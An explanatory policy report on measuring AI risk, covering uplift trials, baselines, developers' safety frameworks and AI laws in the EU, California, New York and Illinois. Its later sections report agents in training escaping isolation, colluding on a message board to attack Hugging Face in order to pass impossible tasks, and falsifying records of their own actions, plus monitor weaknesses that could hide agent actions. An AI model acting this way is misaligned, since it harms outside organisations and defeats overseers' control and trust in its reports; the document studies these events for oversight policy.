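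The team then coached 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly. When the team limited it to the debaters' pace of about 55 words every minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. AI seems to win largely by making more factual claims, accurate or not. It made about 37 per conversation at normal speed and 12 when slowed down. Nobody has to slow an AI down in real use, so the normal version is the right one for judging risk.

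In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the claim that AI was over three times as effective is less certain than the difference of about 15 pence.

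When the team contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These results apply to paid volunteers who chat with a stranger by text. The team disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages but may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. AI replaced the human persuaders instead of helping them, so the study does not measure uplift in the strict sense, which would require comparing canvassers who use AI with canvassers who do not.

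The persuasion study measured its effects much more precisely than the laboratory trial because each conversation gave a result within minutes. It had about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, and most of its estimates of AI's lead are accurate to within about 1.5 points.

### A comparison that moves

"The tools people would otherwise use" change every year. If they include last year's AI models, each new model may add little while the total keeps growing, much as each generation of fisheries scientists sees only a small decline. Suppose 2% of beginners can complete a dangerous task without AI, and each new model raises that by two percentage points:

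| Model | Success rate | Added to the previous model | Added to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |

A developer that allows up to three points of uplift over existing models would release all five, even though beginners would end up six times as likely to succeed. If the developer measured uplift against having no AI, the second model would already exceed the limit.

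Comparing each model with the previous one also makes the danger harder to detect. By the formula above, a trial would need about 2,550 people per group to detect the step from 6% to 8%, but only about 100 per group to detect the whole rise from 2% to 12%. A developer that ran small trials this way could find no significant uplift five times in a row.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline includes only older technology, such as what people had in 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do so clearly.

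The post-AI baseline shows what a developer would achieve by withholding one more model, which is useful to a company deciding on a release. The pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has added altogether. Governments need both figures because no single company is responsible for the total, so developers should report both.

### Clauses about other companies' models

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that describe how AI developers will handle dangerous capabilities. As of October 2025, 13 organisations had published one, and at least six of the frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparison with competitors' models.

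- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds without equivalent measures, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI could do the same if it had rigorously confirmed the situation and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
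- Google DeepMind might adjust the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Microsoft considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published.
- Amazon looked for material uplift beyond public research or "existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other AI models.
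- Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Meta's wording has the oddest consequence. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines. The worker might have fallen ill even if any one mine had taken precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each mine liable.

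The clauses rest on the sensible argument that stricter measures on one model achieve little if a determined attacker can use an equally capable, freely available model without safeguards. This holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing by using both. The argument fails for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of users who receive it.

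A developer also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Judging a rival's model from outside is harder, and a company that would save money by lowering its safeguards may not judge neutrally.

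OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the six, but a developer could meet them while lowering its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

Other industries do use relative standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk does not rise. A new AI model is added to those already available, and people can keep using an open-weight model indefinitely.

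For open-weight releases, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing the model with existing tools and proprietary models, but finds that most evaluations do not do this systematically. It adds that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

### Cost, ethics and outdated results

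Developers have reasons to avoid these trials, including the time they take. Participants in Hong's trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total, and a trial with 320 people per group would take about 95,000 hours. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, whose studies had a median of only 110 participants.

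One of those researchers suggested a cheaper source of evidence. Companies often release a product in stages because they cannot supply everyone at once. If they chose at random who got it first, researchers could compare early users with those still waiting. This would work better for studying productivity than weapons, because a company should not release a dangerous capability to measure its risks.

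A trial realistic enough to reveal the danger may also teach participants a dangerous skill, which is an ethical problem. Hong's team used harmless stand-ins, got approval from an ethics board and had outside experts authorise publication. Would-be attackers, the people who matter most, do not volunteer, so researchers study students or professionals with different motives.

Secrecy makes the results harder to use. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because of security or commercial concerns. Public registration would help. If a developer registered a trial's design, main outcome and sample size beforehand, outsiders would know the trial existed even if the details had to stay secret, and the developer could not quietly switch to a more convenient outcome afterwards. The registration could also state what result would lead to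 stronger safeguards.

The most serious practical objection is that trials are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and the team published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. Two new models came out during the trial, and the participants were allowed to use them. One of the interviewed researchers described a model that began refusing more requests while its name stayed the same, so participants in a three-month study might use different systems without anyone noticing. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

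Trials would start sooner if organisers prepared them before a model existed. They could choose the tasks, obtain ethical approval, register the design and recruit volunteers, then begin as soon as the developer provided access.

A standing control group would save more. Organisers would keep recruiting from the same population and randomly assign each new volunteer to work without AI or with one of the current models. Testing four models separately takes eight groups of 320, or 2,560 people. With a shared control group, it takes five groups, or 1,600 people. The controls have to take part at the same time as the people using AI. Otherwise, the organisers would be relying on a historical background rate, with the same problems as in vaccine monitoring.

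Even a standing group will not stay free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots at home. In Hong's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In a few years, it will be harder to find volunteers who developed their skills without AI. Researchers who want a pre-AI baseline for the models of 2030 should therefore measure now how people perform without AI, and keep the tasks and scoring rules unchanged.

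## Laws that make AI developers produce and share evidence

Most developers of frontier AI still decide for themselves which tests and trials to run and who sees the results. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that take some of these decisions away from them. Researchers disagree about whether lawmakers should wait for good evidence of harm before regulating AI or use regulation to get that evidence.

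### The case for waiting

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. That month Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, made a case for caution that runs roughly like this:

1. AI has benefits as well as risks, so a badly aimed law may do more harm than good.
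2. Scientists understand the risks poorly. They disagree about which ones matter most, whether and when they will materialise, and who should deal with them.
3. Legislators who pass major laws without understanding the risks are therefore likely to aim badly.
4. So "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence.

The 17 researchers did not oppose all regulation. They thought transparency requirements would help people analyse the risks, and that a register of capable models might too. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance how policy should respond to possible developments, such as a specific capability. Those developments would in effect be triggers, and people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared.

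But the statement does not define "highly committal" or specify how much evidence would be enough. A legislator could not tell from it whether a duty to report incidents needs as much evidence as a ban. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

### The case for regulating to get evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. Their first premise is that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they cannot observe a disaster that has not happened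 yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The second premise is that an industry facing regulation gains from delay and can always ask for more research, as tobacco companies did. The third is that *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, differ from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these cost less and produce the missing information.

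Both sides can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new class of models might be dangerous. If it is and nobody restricts it, the damage is 1,000. A restriction prevents the damage but costs 150 whether or not the models are dangerous. A reporting law costs 5 and has an 80% chance of revealing a real danger in time for the government to restrict the models.

| Policy | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 10% | If it is 20% |
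|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 150 | 150 |
| Wait | 100 | 200 |
| Require reports and restrict if they reveal a danger | 37 | 69 |

Someone who puts the chance at 10% should oppose an immediate restriction and someone who puts it at 20% should support one, but both should prefer the reporting law. The law's advantage depends on the quality of the reports. If they revealed a danger in time in only 5% of cases, the law's burdens would outweigh its benefits for the person who says 10%. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would lead governments to restrict harmless models.

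Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. A note added in October 2024 said that some had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The statement should have disclosed these ties, as with Siegel's paper on methane, but the omission does not make its argument wrong.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

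Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for governments. All are process rules, and none depends on which risk someone thinks is most serious.

1. Set up public institutes to study risks and evaluate AI systems.
2. Make developers register frontier models, including those they do not release.
3. Make them document each model's intended uses, behaviour and scale.
4. Require internal risk assessments.
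5. Require risk assessments by independent third parties.
6. Require reports on the risks to society and the developer's plans to reduce them.
7. Require regular reports on how people use the models and with what effects.
8. Require a description of security measures, without details that would help a thief.
9. Require records of computing power, including who supplies it and where it is.
10. Require developers to document whether and how they can shut a model down.
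11. Give these documents to the authorities in full and to the public with redactions.
12. Let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers.
13. Label content that AI has generated.
14. Protect and reward whistleblowers.
15. Require prompt reports of serious incidents.

In February 2025, by their count, the EU fully met nine of these and partly met another five. The United States met only the first. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared met the twelfth. It is meant to counter the warning lawyers commonly give companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. If every developer has to keep records and courts can compare them, a company that wrote down little would look worse than its peers.

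They consider two objections, one of which is that the objectives would burden developers. They answer that process rules are much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to even the most demanding practices. This is a fair answer for a company that keeps its promises, and a law would also stop that company from dropping them later. It is less convincing for companies that have made no such promises.

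The other objection is that reports could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not be shielded from information. This reply holds if the information is sound. But a developer required to report can still choose which tests to run and how to describe them, so the duty alone does not remove the bias they complain about. Independent assessment, their fifth objective, therefore matters more than most of the others.

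### Where the California report stands

After his veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 statement, was one of the study's two lead writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues kept the 2024 statement's focus on marginal risk but took a broader view of evidence, counting simulations, comparisons with past cases and reasoning from theory. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

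They also recommended policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They are close to Casper's position on these measures, so the dispute is now mainly about substantive rules.

The report's historical cases support independent checks. From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies accurately modelled global warming while publicly stressing the uncertainty. Outsiders could not compare the public statements with the internal research. The report does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. But all its cautionary examples involve warnings that proved correct. A study that also included feared disasters that never happened would better show how often early action is worthwhile.

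### Four laws compared

The table treats each law as a data-sharing protocol. The EU column combines the AI Act with its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
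|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California | Same thresholds as California |
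| What | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incidents | Safety framework, release reports, incidents | As in California, plus an annual audit and a statement of ownership |
| To whom | The Commission's AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
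| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What may be withheld | Very little from the AI Office, much from the public | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | Similar to California | Similar, and the state may see only a redacted audit report |
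| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

All four laws use computing power as a proxy for danger. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in use. Casper and colleagues answer that a poor threshold matters much less in a process rule because, at worst, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The EU law would still cover it, but the three American laws would not. Legislators would have to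 lower the threshold regularly to keep such models covered.

### The EU's safety report and the Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how. Most of the leading developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

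Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a *Safety and Security Model Report* by the time it places the model on the European market. The report describes the model, its safeguards, the evaluation results and how the developer assessed the risks. It also explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what conditions would invalidate that judgement. These conditions are close to a trigger, although the developer writes them.

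If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided it has sent an interim version. The developer does not need approval before release in either case. The Commission may therefore read about a danger after the model is released, so the report is better suited to monitoring than to prevention.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. When the Commission formally requests information, it states the legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline, and warns of the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. It made its first binding requests in late August 2026.

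These requests mean that a company can no longer decide alone what its report leaves out. If an answer is inadequate, the Commission can test the model directly. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute can only ask for access. The EU's possible fines are also much larger than those in the American states. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

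### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went beyond California and New York by requiring independent audits. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it was meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

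Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a safety framework from January 2028. The framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The annual audit then works like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
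2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that auditors read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The report also has to disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
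4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit checks compliance with the law, including whether the developer has followed its own framework. It does not establish that a model is safe. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the weapons tests it promised, but a company that set its danger threshold too high could still pass.

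The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. "We will run 300 trials before release" is easier to enforce than "we will test appropriately." The law partly addresses this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then see when a company weakens a specific promise, but this doesn't help if the promise was vague from the start.

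The developer also chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor who reports many faults may lose the next contract. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could add the audit fees to that charge and appoint the auditors itself.

In 2027, Illinois requires release reports to summarise risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but it does not require developers to have a framework until 2028. In practice, California's law already requires the large developers to have one.

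The Illinois General Assembly excluded risks from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". For this kind of risk, the law uses a pre-AI baseline, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous advice. Companies' own policies often leave open whether the baseline includes other AI models.

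### What counts as an incident

The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Developers have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

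- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not normally have to report it to Illinois. Under the EU's code, the theft of weights is a serious incident, and the developer has five days to report it.

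The Illinois definition is too narrow for monitoring. If a fault injures someone in 1% of cases, a regulator that is told only about injuries would, on average, get its first report at the hundredth occurrence. If developers had to report every fault, it could investigate after the first. Reporting everything would swamp a small agency, but thefts of model weights and serious losses of control should be rare enough to report even when nobody is hurt.

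Every company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the law's main penalty clause, which sets the fines for failing to report, covers only large developers.

### Reports that cannot be compared

None of the four laws prescribes a common set of tests. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries so that outsiders can verify claims about models, but it does not specify which figures the summaries must contain. One developer might have its model attempt an attack ten times and another 300 times, and both could report that their model never succeeded, so a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the models equally safe.

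Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain why early laws tend to be this loose. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The researchers recommend starting with broad principles and close supervision while regulators lack expertise and information, then moving towards specific rules as they learn more.

This is good advice about safety measures, because nobody yet knows which ones work best, but it is a weaker reason to leave the reporting format open. A regulator that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still ask which version a company tested, how many attempts it made, what tools and computing budget it allowed, and what people achieved without AI. If each company chooses its own format for several years, the early reports may be too hard to compare to serve as a baseline, like catches from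 ships that used different nets.

### Measurements from before a model exists

Most of the required reports describe a model that is ready for release. The EU requires information earliest, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. This notice includes no measurements of anything the model might change.

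The laws also do not require anyone to record background rates of harm, or how well people do without AI, before a model's release. The companies know what people use their models for, but the three state laws do not require regular reports on this. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that there is still very little evidence on the range of uses.

### Sharing reports between governments

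Illinois may share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not have to. Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. A European regulator and an Illinois regulator could therefore each hold part of the evidence about a fault without knowing that the other held more.

The states' annual summaries could also lead researchers to double-count incidents. If a company reports one incident to California, New York and Illinois, and each state publishes an anonymous total, a researcher who adds up the totals would count three incidents. The seabed authority's database had a similar problem with duplicated samples. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent double counting without revealing the company's name.

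Governments also have no established way to agree on what the reports mean. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, build scientific consensus through a process modelled on the UN's climate panel. NeurIPS could bring the researchers together, but it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest because many of its participants work for AI companies and it depends heavily on industry funding.

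### Trade secrets and security

Developers can reasonably object that detailed reports would help competitors. The American laws let them remove trade secrets from published documents. Illinois requires them to describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years.

The developer makes the first decision about what counts as secret, and the state has no express right to the unredacted audit report. This is a weakness because the auditor may have seen proof of a serious problem that the officials who enforce the law cannot read. The EU's arrangement is better in this respect because the AI Office gets an almost complete report, with more withheld from the public.

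Giving governments more information creates a security problem, because a collection of reports on which models can help build weapons, and how their safeguards fail, would be valuable to spies and criminals. Illinois allows only officials who need the reports on internal use to see them, and exempts both these and the incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. As a result, outsiders can check very little. The state's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2029, two years after reporting begins.

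Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. A developer can publish how many times it ran a test and how often the model succeeded without revealing the questions or the method. Regulators could require developers to publish these figures and keep dangerous details in the confidential version.

### The burden on companies

Levi and colleagues describe the American laws as an emerging "patchwork", which would mean extra work for companies that operate in several states. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three states share the same basic template. A developer can reuse much of its framework and many of its release reports, although the deadlines and recipients differ. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least equivalent and includes independent audits. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from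 the most expensive duties.

The objection to compulsory audits is stronger. During the debate in Illinois, a senator complained that the bill would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Lawmakers then added requirements for competence and independence. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports.

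TechNet is right that the standards are missing, but that is a reason to write them before the audits begin. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half from the bill's passage to prepare. The most useful preparation would be to agree on what evidence auditors have to examine and how to record it. Otherwise two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and the first years of audits would show little about whether developers had improved.

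## Training, internal use and limited release: when the activity begins

Most reports required by the new AI laws are due when a developer releases a model. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applies at release would not have covered that model, so regulators need to decide what counts as the start of the activity.

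### Five possible starting points

| Starting point | Evidence available by then | Harm possible from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Results from earlier and smaller models, and tests of the half-trained model | An agent escapes from its test environment, or thieves copy the weights |
| Internal use | Tests of the trained model, then records of how staff use it | Staff misuse the model, or it misuses its access to company code and systems |
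| Outside testing | Results from people who do not work for the developer | A test reaches real systems, or a tester leaks the model |
| Limited release | Experience of selected customers with real tasks | Customers misuse the model, or it makes costly mistakes in their systems |
| General release | Records of use by millions of people, and incident reports | Widespread misuse and effects on whole industries |

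The stages can overlap, and a research model may never reach the last three.

Early in 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue unintended goals while staff are training or using it. Testing before release therefore suits AI less well than it suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A developer can withdraw a released model but can't easily undo the training, because the weights remain worth stealing. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it also recommended forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, and testing for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest.

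When the activity starts depends on the harm. A model without users cannot change hiring, so employment researchers can take their baseline just before general release. For theft of the model's weights, the activity starts once the weights are worth stealing. For an agent breaking out of its test environment, the activity starts when the developer first lets the model run commands, which may be in the middle of training.

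### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Events in 2026 support METR's warning about unintended goals. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep isolated found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet during training in May. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both late that month. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise what the messages meant, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed after repairs.

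The agents then built a new message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given an impossible task and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and refused to take part.

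The 1,200 were only the agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the attackers made up more than half of the board's users but probably less than 4% of all the agents. Neither figure predicts what one agent would do alone, because the agents influenced each other. For the same reason, 300 clean tests of isolated agents provide little reassurance if one agent can find a way out and tell hundreds of others.

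OpenAI could have spotted some of the danger earlier. Its models had never solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Both would have been useful proxy indicators, but OpenAI worked them out only during its investigation.

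Hugging Face learned of the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the break-in began and seven or eight weeks after its team had seen the first signs. It told the public on 21 July.

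### When the measurement causes the harm

OpenAI ran the July evaluation to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, and it deliberately used weaker safeguards than in its products. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. So the set-up that best reveals a dangerous ability may also be the most dangerous to run.

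Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%.

The public often learned of such events late. An AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged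 that 80 incidents showed a loss of control.

METR's advice to test earlier therefore needs a condition, because an earlier test can cause the harm earlier. Arctic scientists planned to check the seabed with a camera before trawling it, and companies that want to test mining equipment must submit an environmental impact statement at least a year ahead. A developer could likewise file a short statement before a hazardous evaluation, saying how it will isolate the agents, who will watch them and what would make it stop the evaluation.

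The agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Seabed surveys don't have this problem, because a contractor may miscount the animals but the animals cannot change the record. Developers therefore need at least one record of an agent's actions that the agent cannot access.

### Rules for models used only inside a company

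OpenAI's own rules did not fit the July case well. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required models with "High" capability to have adequate safeguards before release. Only models at the next level, "Critical", needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them. OpenAI first designated a model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in September 2026, so in July the development rule applied to none of its models.

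OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The July model did get around oversight, but a regulator reading the framework in May could not have told which internal models OpenAI would include.

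The Illinois law will have a gap too, because it counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and the July intrusion injured nobody. A developer would have to report a similar intrusion only if it met another test, such as the one for deceiving the developer.

Regulators could avoid defining internal deployment by requiring a report whenever an agent, at any stage, gets outside the systems its developer authorised. METR acknowledges that keeping an unreleased model secret gives some protection against theft. A confidential report to the regulator would preserve most of that protection, and the organisation whose systems the agent entered should be told immediately.

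### Pauses that the companies could end themselves

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

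OpenAI paused a second time after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and got limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and that some agents escaped and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access.

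OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether one exists that is harder to exploit. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

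The pauses set OpenAI back but gave it time to make repairs. They were also conditional prohibitions in which OpenAI itself set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and benefited from resuming. An outside body could have checked the repairs before training restarted, as a minister must check the safeguards before fracking can begin in England.

By late August OpenAI had adopted something close to a trigger. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that cuts off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If a person has to judge the alert first, the review of up to 30 minutes can add far more delay than the shutdown itself.

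The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's claim that an AI monitor caught the September incident. No such monitor was running on the July evaluations. The company also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from that breach, so it may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

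### Safety cases before training

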